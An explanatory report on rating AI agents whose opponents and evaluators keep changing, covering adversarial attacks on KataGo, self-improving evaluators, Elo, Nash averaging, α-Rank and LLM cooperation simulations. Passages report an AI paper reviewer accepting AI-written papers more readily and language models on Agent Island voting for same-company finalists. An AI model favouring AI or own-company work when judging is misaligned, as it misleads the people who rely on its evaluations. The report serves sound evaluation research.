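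The final KataGo version had clearly improved against the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few percent of its games to them. The ninth adversary, trained after that version, still won 42% of games when KataGo made 65,536 search steps per move. Two other new adversaries, which had never met the intermediate versions, did well only against shallow search. *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page about the experiment, gives their win rates as 81% and 91.5% at 512 steps, and 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence therefore helped a good deal against some new attacks when KataGo searched deeply, but not against all of them.

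Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computing as training the final KataGo version, counting KataGo's original training. But within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

Using a different kind of neural network did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. The program lost 78% of games to an adversary retrained against it, even with 65,536 search steps per move.

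These win rates do not apply to current programs. Training has continued, and KataGo announced a large new network in April 2026. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can still beat the best programs by "playing dumb" with messy moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description resembles the known attack, but he made the remark in a livestream without providing game records or naming a version, so it is weak evidence about the newest network.

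### When the evaluator changes too

The rules of Go determine the winner, regardless of who is playing. Developers often use another AI agent to judge scientific papers or mathematical proofs, and they may want to improve that judge too. If an agent's paper acceptance rate then drops from 60% to 50%, its papers may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, address this in a system whose agents rewrite their own code. The system improves working agents, such as paper writers, alongside the evaluators that judge them. It divides the process into periods called epochs:

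1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the working agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers to the evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. This set is the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it has a higher score on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the rest, including results from running code against tests, and has the new evaluator judge saved work when it needs a new score.

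The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious score, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of examples the evaluator has judged correctly and incorrectly. This distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. An evaluator that has been right 80 times out of 100 scores about 0.73. A challenger that has been right 9 times out of 10 scores about 0.64, so it does not take over until more evidence supports it.

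If every candidate's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the anchor, choosing the highest estimate guarantees that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η,

where Q is true accuracy on the anchor. With errors of at most 3 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

Deleting the old scores matters because, when Iacob and colleagues kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. Ending each epoch after twice as many evaluations as the one before limits the extra work, since repeating all the deleted evaluations then adds up to at most twice the total budget.

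An evaluator's accuracy on the anchor and a coding agent's success on fixed tests remain comparable across epochs, but a paper writer's acceptance rate is comparable only within an epoch. To compare writers from different epochs, Iacob and colleagues had a fixed panel of four AI reviewers judge the writers' papers.

At about the same search cost, the panel of four reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by a writer from the new system and 21.8% of those by a writer from a system with a fixed evaluator. One reviewer came from the new system itself, but the new system's writer still led without that reviewer, by 42.0% to 25.7%. Acceptance rates varied widely between reviewers, with one accepting 2% of the new writer's papers and another accepting 81%.

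The results for proofs are less convincing. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, its prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed prover averaged 4.08.

### How fixed references go out of date

The paper-reviewing experiment also shows how an anchor can stop resembling the work agents now produce. The anchor consisted of papers with known accept or reject decisions. The fixed-evaluator system selected a reviewer for its accuracy on these papers, but that reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Its score on the anchor could not be used to detect this leniency.

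Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting AI-written papers that displaced reviewers had accepted, and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. But it was less accurate on the anchor papers than the lenient reviewer, and accepted only 32% of them although half deserved acceptance. Adding the AI-written papers also changed the selection criterion, so reviewers' combined scores before and after measured different things.

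A reference opponent can also become too easy. Suppose an old agent beats it in 97% of matches and a new agent in 98%, a gain of one point. Against a stronger reference, the same agents would win 40% and 55%, a gain of 15 points. An evaluator who has saved the old agent can change references and keep earlier and later results comparable by testing both agents against both references.

Developers can also train an agent to beat a known reference opponent without making it much safer against others. The original Go adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 97% to zero, so anyone who tested KataGo only against that adversary would think the weakness was completely fixed. Training a new adversary each time avoids this problem, but a new adversary may be stronger simply because it had a larger training budget.

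Evaluators can instead keep the training method and budget fixed and let the opponent change. Tseng and colleagues partly do this when they define one kind of robustness by the computing needed to train a successful adversary. Against their final KataGo version at 256 search steps per move, a new adversary won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had needed more training than that to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 steps, the new adversary's win rate levelled off at 4% after about 1,400 GPU-days. The original had reached 97% against the undefended version after about 2,200.

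By this measure, nine rounds of defence helped KataGo little at shallow search and much more at deep search. The measure still depends on the adversary's starting point, since the ninth adversary, which built on eight earlier ones, succeeded at deep search and the newcomer did not. Attack methods also improve, so an evaluator who adopts a better one needs to run it against saved older versions of the agent before comparing them with newer ones.

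## Ratings and meta-games for a changing pool of agents

Evaluators often rank agents by reducing the results of many matches to one rating per agent, as leaderboards do for chess players, Go programs and language models. An agent's rating depends partly on which other agents were in the pool, and rating methods differ in how they handle this.

### From match results to a meta-game

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games:

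| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – |

All three agents average 50%. Suppose a developer then enters an exact copy of B under another name. The two copies split their games evenly, and the averages become 63% for A, 50% for each copy of B and 37% for C, although no agent has changed. A rises because it usually beats B, which now appears twice, and C falls because it usually loses to B. Something similar can happen when several companies enter agents built on the same language model.

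A meta-game treats such a table as the payoffs of a game. Each player's only move is to choose which agent to send, and the payoff is that agent's average result against the agent the other player sends. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a player who chooses between versions of the Go program AlphaGo instead of choosing where to put a stone. In this approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers estimate the payoffs by running the agents against one another, then study the table with game theory. A master tournament between generations produces the same kind of table.

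Evaluators can add an agent to the table with little extra work. Twenty frozen agents form 190 pairs, and a newcomer adds only 20. The ranking of the existing agents may change even though their old results remain valid, because every rating method weights an agent's opponents in some way and the newcomer changes the weights.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess. It gives each player a rating r and predicts that A will beat B with probability

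p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. After each game, A's rating changes to

r_A + K(S − p),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is usually 16 or 32. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If K is 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points and beating one rated 400 points lower earns about 3.

Elo accounts for the overall strength of an agent's opponents, but not for cycles, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratings settle where each player's predicted average score equals its actual one. In this cycle, all three agents settle at the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every pairing. If a copy of B joins and every pair plays equally often, A settles at +72, both copies of B at 0 and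 C at −72. Elo then gives A a 70% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 10%.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle like this among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The researchers' own extension, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent extra numbers that describe which kinds of opponent it tends to beat. It predicted the right favourite in all three pairings.

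Elo ratings depend on the schedule as well as on the pool of agents. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that if no set of Elo ratings reproduces the true win rates exactly, there are at least two schedules that lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. In their example with three agents, an organiser could put any of them first by choosing which pair never meets, without changing the win rates. If A and C never meet, A settles 382 points above B, and B settles 382 points above C. If A and B never meet, B finishes first, and if B and C never meet, C does.

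### How well Elo predicts real results

Despite these problems, Elo often predicts real matches well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) examined eight sets of results, including online chess, professional tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Statistical tests rejected Elo's model of win probabilities in all eight. The paper also found that players' skills and the choice of opponents changed over time.

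Several systems then predicted each game from the games before it. The table gives the average prediction error (log loss) for five of the data sets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Past win rate of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
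| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo or a close relative beat the more complex systems in every data set except Hearthstone, though only by a tiny margin in Chatbot Arena. Multidimensional Elo, one of these relatives, was slightly better than plain Elo in chess and Go.

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total error into two parts. One is the error that the best fixed set of ratings, chosen in hindsight, would have made. The other is regret, the additional error made while learning the ratings. More complex systems can fit cycles, which reduces the first part, but they require estimating far more numbers. For 1,000 players, Elo estimates 1,000 numbers, while a table of pairwise win rates has 499,500. When each player has only a few dozen games, regret makes up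 most of the error and Elo does better.

For N players and T games, Elo's regret per game, meaning how much worse it predicts than the best fixed ratings, is at most proportional to √(N/T), even if players improve or the schedule changes. Low regret doesn't guarantee good predictions, because the best fixed ratings may themselves predict poorly if strengths change a great deal. In simulations with changing strengths and skill-based matchmaking, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while multidimensional Elo became much worse.

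These results support using Elo to predict the outcomes of matches that organisers actually arrange. Elo ratings still depend on the pool, however, and Tang and colleagues warn that some schedules lead Elo to rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles. An evaluator with 20 agents and 1,000 games per pair has little need for Elo because she can publish the win rates directly. Elo is much easier to justify on a leaderboard where new models keep arriving with few games.

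### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to produce ratings that copies of an agent could not distort. The method first converts each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2.

Next, two imaginary players each pick a team, which gives each agent a probability of being sent to play. A player's payoff is the expected log-odds that its agent wins. In a Nash equilibrium of this meta-game, each player picks a team that no other team beats on average. An agent's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that team.

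For A, B and C, the only unbeatable team sends each agent a third of the time. A then scores (0 + 2.2 − 2.2)/3 = 0, and so do the others. After the copy of B enters, B and its copy must together still appear a third of the time, but the players can split that third between the two agents in any way. Nash averaging chooses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads the weight most evenly, so B and its copy each get a sixth. All four ratings are 0.

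With this method, an evaluator does not have to decide which agents are too similar to include. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating is its result against that agent alone. Adding weak agents for the leaders to beat therefore does not change the existing ratings.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to agents and tasks, with one player choosing the agent and the other choosing the hardest task. They compared 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games, using results that are long out of date. The human tied with the best programs because the equilibrium put its weight on a small group of games that evened out the agents' strengths.

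### α-Rank

Omidshafiei and colleagues objected to ranking agents by Nash equilibrium because an equilibrium can be very hard to compute, a game may have several, and populations that adapt step by step may never reach one. They proposed ranking agents by how long an evolving population would spend using each.

In the simplest version of α-Rank, everyone in a population uses the same agent. Occasionally one member tries another agent at random. The new agent either spreads to the whole population or dies out, and it is more likely to spread if it does well against the current one. The parameter α determines how strongly the results affect its chance of spreading. An agent's score is the long-run share of time that the population spends using it. In games where players have different roles, each role has its own population.

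Suppose α is so large that an agent always takes over if it usually beats the current one and never does if it usually loses. With only A, B and C, the population cycles through the three agents and spends a third of its time on each.

The copy of B changes that. Members now have three alternatives to try. If everyone uses A, only C can take over, and if everyone uses B or its copy, only A can. In either case, the population changes after three tries on average. But if everyone uses C, either copy of B can take over, so the population changes after one and a half tries on average. It therefore spends 40% of its time on A, 20% on each copy of B and 20% on C.

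A now ranks first because of a duplicate, and Nash averaging prevents this kind of distortion. Whether the new ranking is a mistake depends on what the duplicate represents. If the duplicate is a separate product that gives users another chance to find a way to beat C, C really is in a weaker position.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging gives ratings that don't change when copies of an agent are added, but it works only for two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extends this property to games with any number of players, including games where players share some interests.

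They use a looser kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from probabilities that everyone knows. The probabilities are in equilibrium if no player would expect to gain by ignoring the coordinator and always using the same strategy. The deviation rating of strategy a for player p is what p would expect to gain by doing so:

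rating = E[payoff from always playing a] − E[payoff from following the coordinator].

In equilibrium, a player's expected gain from switching to any one strategy is never above zero. Because a game usually has many such equilibria, Marris and colleagues select the most stable one by making the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixing it, and then doing the same for the next largest until every strategy has a rating. Copying a strategy only repeats a condition already in the calculation, so no other rating changes. When there are two players with opposed interests, the ratings equal the Nash average apart from a constant.

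The methods give these results for the running example:

| Method | A, B and C | After the copy: A, B, copy of B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 50% each | 63%, 50%, 50%, 37% |
| Elo | 0 each | +72, 0, 0, −72 |
| α-Rank | 33% each | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Nash averaging | 0 each | 0 each |
| Deviation rating | 0 each | 0 each |

Marris and colleagues used the method to rate language models from their scores on the 18 tasks in the LiveBench benchmark. They object that Nash averaging would judge the models mainly on the hardest tasks. In their game, two players each choose a model and a third chooses the task. The third player's payoff is the gap between the two models' scores, so it prefers tasks on which their scores differ widely. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, tied for first place. Each was strong on a different task, which ordinary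 averages and Elo did not show.

In another experiment, ratings decided which agents stayed in the pool. The researchers started with eight random policies for each player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a game with opposed interests, both average payoffs and deviation ratings moved the pool closer to equilibrium. In a game where interests partly coincided, only deviation ratings did. A leaderboard similarly shapes its own future pool when developers use it to decide which models to keep.

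### Rating the training method

All these ratings apply to agents that already exist. A developer who will soon retrain an agent may care more about how well the training method works. Two runs of the same method can produce agents that behave differently, so playing one agent from each of two methods against each other may reveal little about the methods.

Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat each training method as a strategy. Their procedure has five steps:

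1. Train several agents with each method, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.
2. For each method, draw a new sample of the same size from its seeds, with repeats allowed. With ten seeds, seed 3 might appear twice and seed 7 not at all. The method's strategy is to pick an agent at random from that sample.
3. Build the meta-game from the average payoffs between these strategies. This covers play between agents from different runs of one method as well as play between methods.
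4. Calculate the statistics of interest, such as each method's regret.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how much the statistics vary. Statisticians call this resampling procedure the bootstrap.

Regret here is the amount a method loses by not being the best choice against equilibrium opponents. If σ* is the equilibrium mix of methods and u(m, σ*) is the average payoff of method m against it, then

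regret(m) = maxₖ u(k, σ*) − u(m, σ*),

where k ranges over all the methods in the test. As in Nash averaging, Li and Wellman use the equilibrium with the most even weights. They argue that success against obviously flawed opponents should count for less, because an agent is less likely to meet them.

They compared 17 methods in two versions of a negotiation game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Neither knows what each kind is worth to the other, but all the goods together are worth 10 points to each player, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In one version, the players have ten rounds, and a deal keeps its full value however late it comes. In the other, they have up to 30 rounds, but the game has a 12.5% chance of ending after each round, and the value of a deal shrinks by 6.5% a round.

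Li and Wellman trained ten agents with each learning method, estimated each payoff from 20,000 simulated games and resampled the seeds a million times. The table shows some of the methods' regret in points. R-NaD is a self-play method others had used to reach human level in the board game Stratego. Search means the agent simulates possible continuations before it moves.

| Method | Regret when delay is free | Regret when delay is costly |
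|---|---|---|
| R-NaD, with search added during play | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Gumbel search, in training and play | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| AlphaZero-style search, in training and play | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| Fictitious co-play (trained with partners of varying skill) | 1.116 | 0.360 |
| Never accept an offer | 1.801 | 4.542 |
| Always accept | 3.189 | 1.918 |

The same four methods took the top four places in both versions of the game, although the gap between the top two is well within the margin of error. Adding search during play reduced regret in all five cases that Li and Wellman tested, in both versions. Fictitious co-play ranked 14th when delay carried no penalty and sixth when it did. Its agents often reached agreement, which Li and Wellman suggest was more useful when the players needed to settle quickly.

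Ranking the methods by average payoff against all the methods gave a different order than ranking them by regret. When delay did not reduce payoffs, IDPPO, a self-play method, with search added had the third-highest average but the eighth-lowest regret. R-NaD without search was sixth by average and third by regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to high scores against weak strategies.

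The margins of error cover only the variation between random seeds. They don't account for the possibility that adding an 18th method might change the ranking. They also understate how much an agent may change between releases, because developers usually change the data and the method as well as the seed. Outside evaluators can't carry out step 1 for commercial language models, because they have only one trained model per version and can't train another.

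### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) rates language models in a game whose opponents change as new models join. Seven models play under anonymous names, in the style of the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, they talk in private pairs, argue publicly for why they should stay, and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. To win, a model has to survive the votes without alienating the players it helps eliminate.

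The data cover 999 games and 49 models. There are nearly 86 million ways to choose seven models from 49, so a complete meta-game table is out of reach. Murphy instead uses a Plackett–Luce model, which works like Elo for games with more than two players. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇).

GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64 and a 95% interval from 3.73 to 7.97. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while seven equally skilled players would each win 14%. GPT-5.2 followed at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86, too close to rank the two with confidence.

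The formula accounts for the strength of the opponents. It predicts that GPT-5.5 would win 48% of games against six opponents with a skill of 1, but only 24% against six with a skill of 3, and neither result would change its rating. This matters because Murphy changed the pool, dropping some models that kept losing, were unreliable or cost too much to run, but keeping their earlier games in the data.

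Murphy argues that the benchmark is unlikely to saturate, because a new model can always beat the current leader. But it measures skill only relative to other models, so the Red Queen effect can hide steady progress. Results against older models link ratings from different times, so removing those models from the pool weakens the link.

The rating formula also assumes that a model's skill does not depend on who else is playing, but Murphy's data cast doubt on this. In finals between models from different companies, voters from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than other voters were. The gap was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists, though the Anthropic gap could easily be chance. Since the finalists were anonymous, voters may have been responding to a familiar way of arguing.

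A preference of this size can affect who wins. Suppose an OpenAI finalist has a 50% chance of getting each of the five votes, and so a 50% chance of winning. If two of the voters are also OpenAI models and each is 15.7 percentage points more likely to support it, its chance of winning rises to about 62%. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so the make-up of the pool may explain part of the lead held by the company's models. If another company entered many new models, the ratings could change even if every existing model played as before.

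### Equilibrium opponents and actual opponents

Nash averaging, deviation ratings and Li and Wellman's regret all give weight to the agents that well-informed, self-interested players would choose, which may not be the agents in use. Suppose 60% of users run B and 20% run each of A and C. Against randomly drawn users, A will win 66% of games, B 50% and C 34%, counting matches between copies of the same agent as even. Nash averaging still rates all three the same.

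Both answers are correct, but for different purposes. The shares in use give the better forecast for next week. The equilibrium matters more if users switch freely whenever another agent would win more often. In a cycle like this one, though, they might keep switching and never settle at a third each. Li and Wellman accept that an evaluator with reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents instead.

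Protection against copies also has a drawback. If thousands of companies use the same agent, Nash averaging counts them as one, even though a new agent will meet that opponent thousands of times. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights, and that the equilibrium is only as good as the set of agents used to calculate it.

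A genuinely new agent can overturn an equilibrium that a copy would leave alone. Suppose D joins A, B and C. It beats B in 90% of games and is almost exactly even with A and C. The Nash averages then depend on which side of even it falls:

| | D wins 49% against A and C | D wins 51% against A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of A, B, C and D | 0%, 1%, 49.5%, 49.5% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Rating of A | −1.05 | −0.04 |
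| Rating of B | 0 | −2.20 |
| Rating of C | 0 | −0.04 |
| Rating of D | 0 | 0 |

At 49%, B shares first place and A is last. At 51%, D beats every other agent, so only results against D count, and B drops to last. Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example of an equilibrium that jumps after a tiny change in the data. They mention a smoother alternative, but copies can distort it.

An evaluator would need about 9,600 games per pair to measure D's win rates to within one percentage point. With a few hundred, she could resample the results, as Li and Wellman do with seeds, and count how often B finishes first and how often it finishes last. If she also publishes the full table of win rates, readers can weight the win rates by the share of each agent they expect to meet, and add a row when the next version appears.

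## Simulated populations of old and new language models

The mix of agents in use can depend on their results. Users who see that another agent earns more may switch to it, which changes the opponents everyone else meets. Researchers study this with simulated selection, in which a program repeatedly copies the agents that earn more. They have used it to examine whether newer language models lead to better collective outcomes than the versions they replaced.

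### How a newcomer spreads or dies out

The Moran process, which comes from genetics, keeps a population at a fixed size:

1. Every player plays every other player, and its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The program picks one player to copy. A player with twice the fitness has twice the chance.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, regardless of fitness.
4. The program repeats these steps until all players are of one type.

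A type with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. If a type always earns r times as much as the others, and starts with i of the N players, it takes over with probability

(1 − r⁻ⁱ) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ).

In a population of 12, a single copy of a new version that earns 10% more than the rest has a 13% chance of taking over, compared with 8% if it earns the same. The better version therefore usually dies out when it starts with one copy. If it starts with four, its chance of taking over is 47%.

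In payoff-based imitation, players compare themselves with one another instead. Under a common version, the Fermi rule, a player looks at another player at random and copies its type with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other player's payoff minus its own, and β sets the strength of selection. What β means depends on the units. If β is 1, a gap of half a point gives a 62% chance of copying, and a gap of 5 points gives 99%. Two of the studies below set β to 1, but one scales payoffs from 0 to 1 and the other lets them reach 40, so selection is much stronger in the second. α-Rank uses similar dynamics to rank agents.

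### Old and new models in the same test

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran Moran processes with strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked a language model to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. Each of the 12 players had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every 1,000-round match. Some populations started with four players of each attitude, and others started with eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and recorded which attitude took over.

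The original experiment tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that are now long out of date. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with four later models, using 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggressive players took over after a biased start. If attitude made no difference, they would take over 67% of the time.

| Prompt | Mistakes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
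|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Prose | None | 41% | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| Refine | None | 50% | 59% | 49% | 28% |
| Default | 10% of moves | 41% | 60% | 59% | 52% |
| Prose | 10% of moves | 61% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Refine | 10% of moves | 60% | 62% | 63% | 60% |

The default prompt describes the game directly. The prose prompt presents it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the refine prompt has the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy. In the conditions with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

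With the default prompt and no mistakes, both newer models did much better than their predecessors, but this does not mean that they had become more cooperative. Their aggressive strategies had become worse at dealing with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 21% of rounds and earned 1.56 points a round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's never cooperated and earned 1.00.

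At the start, when eight of the 12 players are aggressive, these payoffs imply that an aggressive player using the older Claude averages 1.51 points a round and a cooperative one 1.84. With the newer Claude, the averages are 1.32 and 2.19. The cooperative players' lead grew from 0.33 to 0.87 points, which is why they took over more often with the newer model.

The change did not hold in the other conditions. With the same prompt and biased start, but with mistakes, aggressive players took over the population 60% of the time with the newer Claude and 41% with the older one. An evaluator who looked at only one of these two conditions would expect the wrong direction of change in the other.

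### Why provider predicted more than generation

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that outcomes depended more on which company trained a model than on its generation. One can check this by comparing how often aggressive players took over in each of the 12 combinations of prompt, starting mix and mistakes. In nine combinations, the widest gap between the four newer models was larger than both changes from an old model to its successor, and in one it equalled the larger change. This widest gap was always between models from different companies. But the largest difference of all was between generations. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini differed by 44 points with the default prompt, a biased start and no mistakes, while the newer models differed by at most 34 points in any combination.

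This comparison is also biased towards the provider explanation, because four models give several chances to find a wide gap and the two old–new pairs give only two. It also does not isolate the provider's effect on strategy. In the 2026 study, each provider's model turned its own strategies into programs, so a difference in coding skill could look like a difference in strategy. This also affects the comparison between generations, because ChatGPT-4o coded every strategy in the original study. GPT-5.4 Mini is also a small model, unlike its predecessor. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges the coding problem and claims only that provider was the strongest correlate of the outcome.

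The newer Claude also seemed to cope better with mistakes, but the difference is not statistically significant. Starting from equal numbers, mistakes cut the share of runs that ended in cooperation by an average of 13 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A percentage from 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 points, and one from 500 runs about 2.2. Each fall is a difference between two such percentages, so the gap of about 7 points between the falls has a standard error of about 7.8 points.

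Counting aggressive outcomes instead reverses the result. In the same runs, mistakes raised the share ending in aggression by an average of 12 percentage points with the older Claude and 17 with the newer one. The two measures can give different results because neutral players can also take over. Neither comparison shows that the newer model is more robust.

These margins cover only chance variation in the Moran process. Every run used the same 75 strategies per model and prompt, and the model might write different ones if asked again.

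Generation matters more in a study where models choose their own moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. Provider was again the strongest predictor of cooperation, but versions from one provider could differ enormously:

| Provider and model line | Cooperation, oldest to newest |
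|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of rounds. Knowing the provider was therefore enough to predict how a large Claude model would behave, but predicting a Gemini Flash model's behavior also required knowing the version. These results do not contradict the Moran experiments, because Affonso measured how often models cooperate without being told to, while the other two studies requested aggressive and cooperative strategies and measured which kind earned more.

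### Group size or selection rule

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger simulation, with bleaker results. Each of 512 users chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The model's strategy then played in groups of four or 64. After four games, each user looked at another user at random and could copy that user's model and attitude, with a probability set by the Fermi rule. Users also occasionally changed one of these choices at random. There were 100 simulations for each combination of game and group size, each lasting 2,000 generations.

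There were three games. In the public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows and is shared equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that collapses if they take too much. The table shows welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). The final share of users who chose the collective attitude is in brackets.

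| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% (40%) | 4% (11%) |
| Collective risk | 57% (18%) | 23% (9%) |
| Common pool | 91% (56%) | 15% (19%) |

Zúñiga Bolívar describes this work as finding that newer models make outcomes worse, which appears to conflict with the Moran results, and asks whether the selection rule or the scale explains the difference. The version the researchers presented in May 2026 compares three current models, so it cannot show whether newer models make outcomes worse. Groups of four and 64 used the same imitation rule, but only the large groups ended close to the worst outcome in the public goods game, so the rule alone does not produce that result.

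But group size did not change by itself. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 point grows to 2, and the group shares it equally. In a group of n players, a contributor gets back 2/n, and gains another 2/n for each other player who contributes:

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of contributing | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Gain from each other contributor | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Others it must persuade to contribute to break even | 1 | 31 |

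A player in a small group can recover its contribution if one other player follows its example, but a player in a large group needs 31 others to do so. An experiment that multiplied contributions by 32 in groups of 64 would keep the first two rows the same as in small groups and show whether group size alone does harm.

Willis and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that some small groups consist entirely of collective players by chance, and these do so well that other users copy them. If this were the main cause, averaging each user's results over more games should weaken cooperation. But when they raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, the collective share in small public goods groups stayed at 40%. It is therefore more likely that small groups cooperate more because players give up less by cooperating in them.

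Changing β to 0.25 or 4 changed the figures but also left large groups at greater risk. But neither study tested the Moran rule in large groups or the Fermi rule in the two-player game, so the choice of rule may still explain part of the difference. The games also differ in whom players can punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish the one opponent that defected. In the group games, players see only how many others cooperated, so anyone who stops contributing to punish a defector also hurts those who cooperated.

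### Why success in self-play does not show adaptation

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a different collective risk game to test whether models respond to their situation or follow a habit. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

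If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average. Contributing therefore leaves the group better off only if p is above one half.

The study covered 3,950 games with five models. In 550 of them, six copies of one model played together, with the games spread across 11 levels of risk. Another 900 games varied the prompt or settings, 1,000 paired one model with five scripted partners, and 1,500 mixed two models at one table. The table shows the results of the 550 self-play games. The best possible average payoff was 25.5 units.

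| Model | Contribution when p = 0 | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
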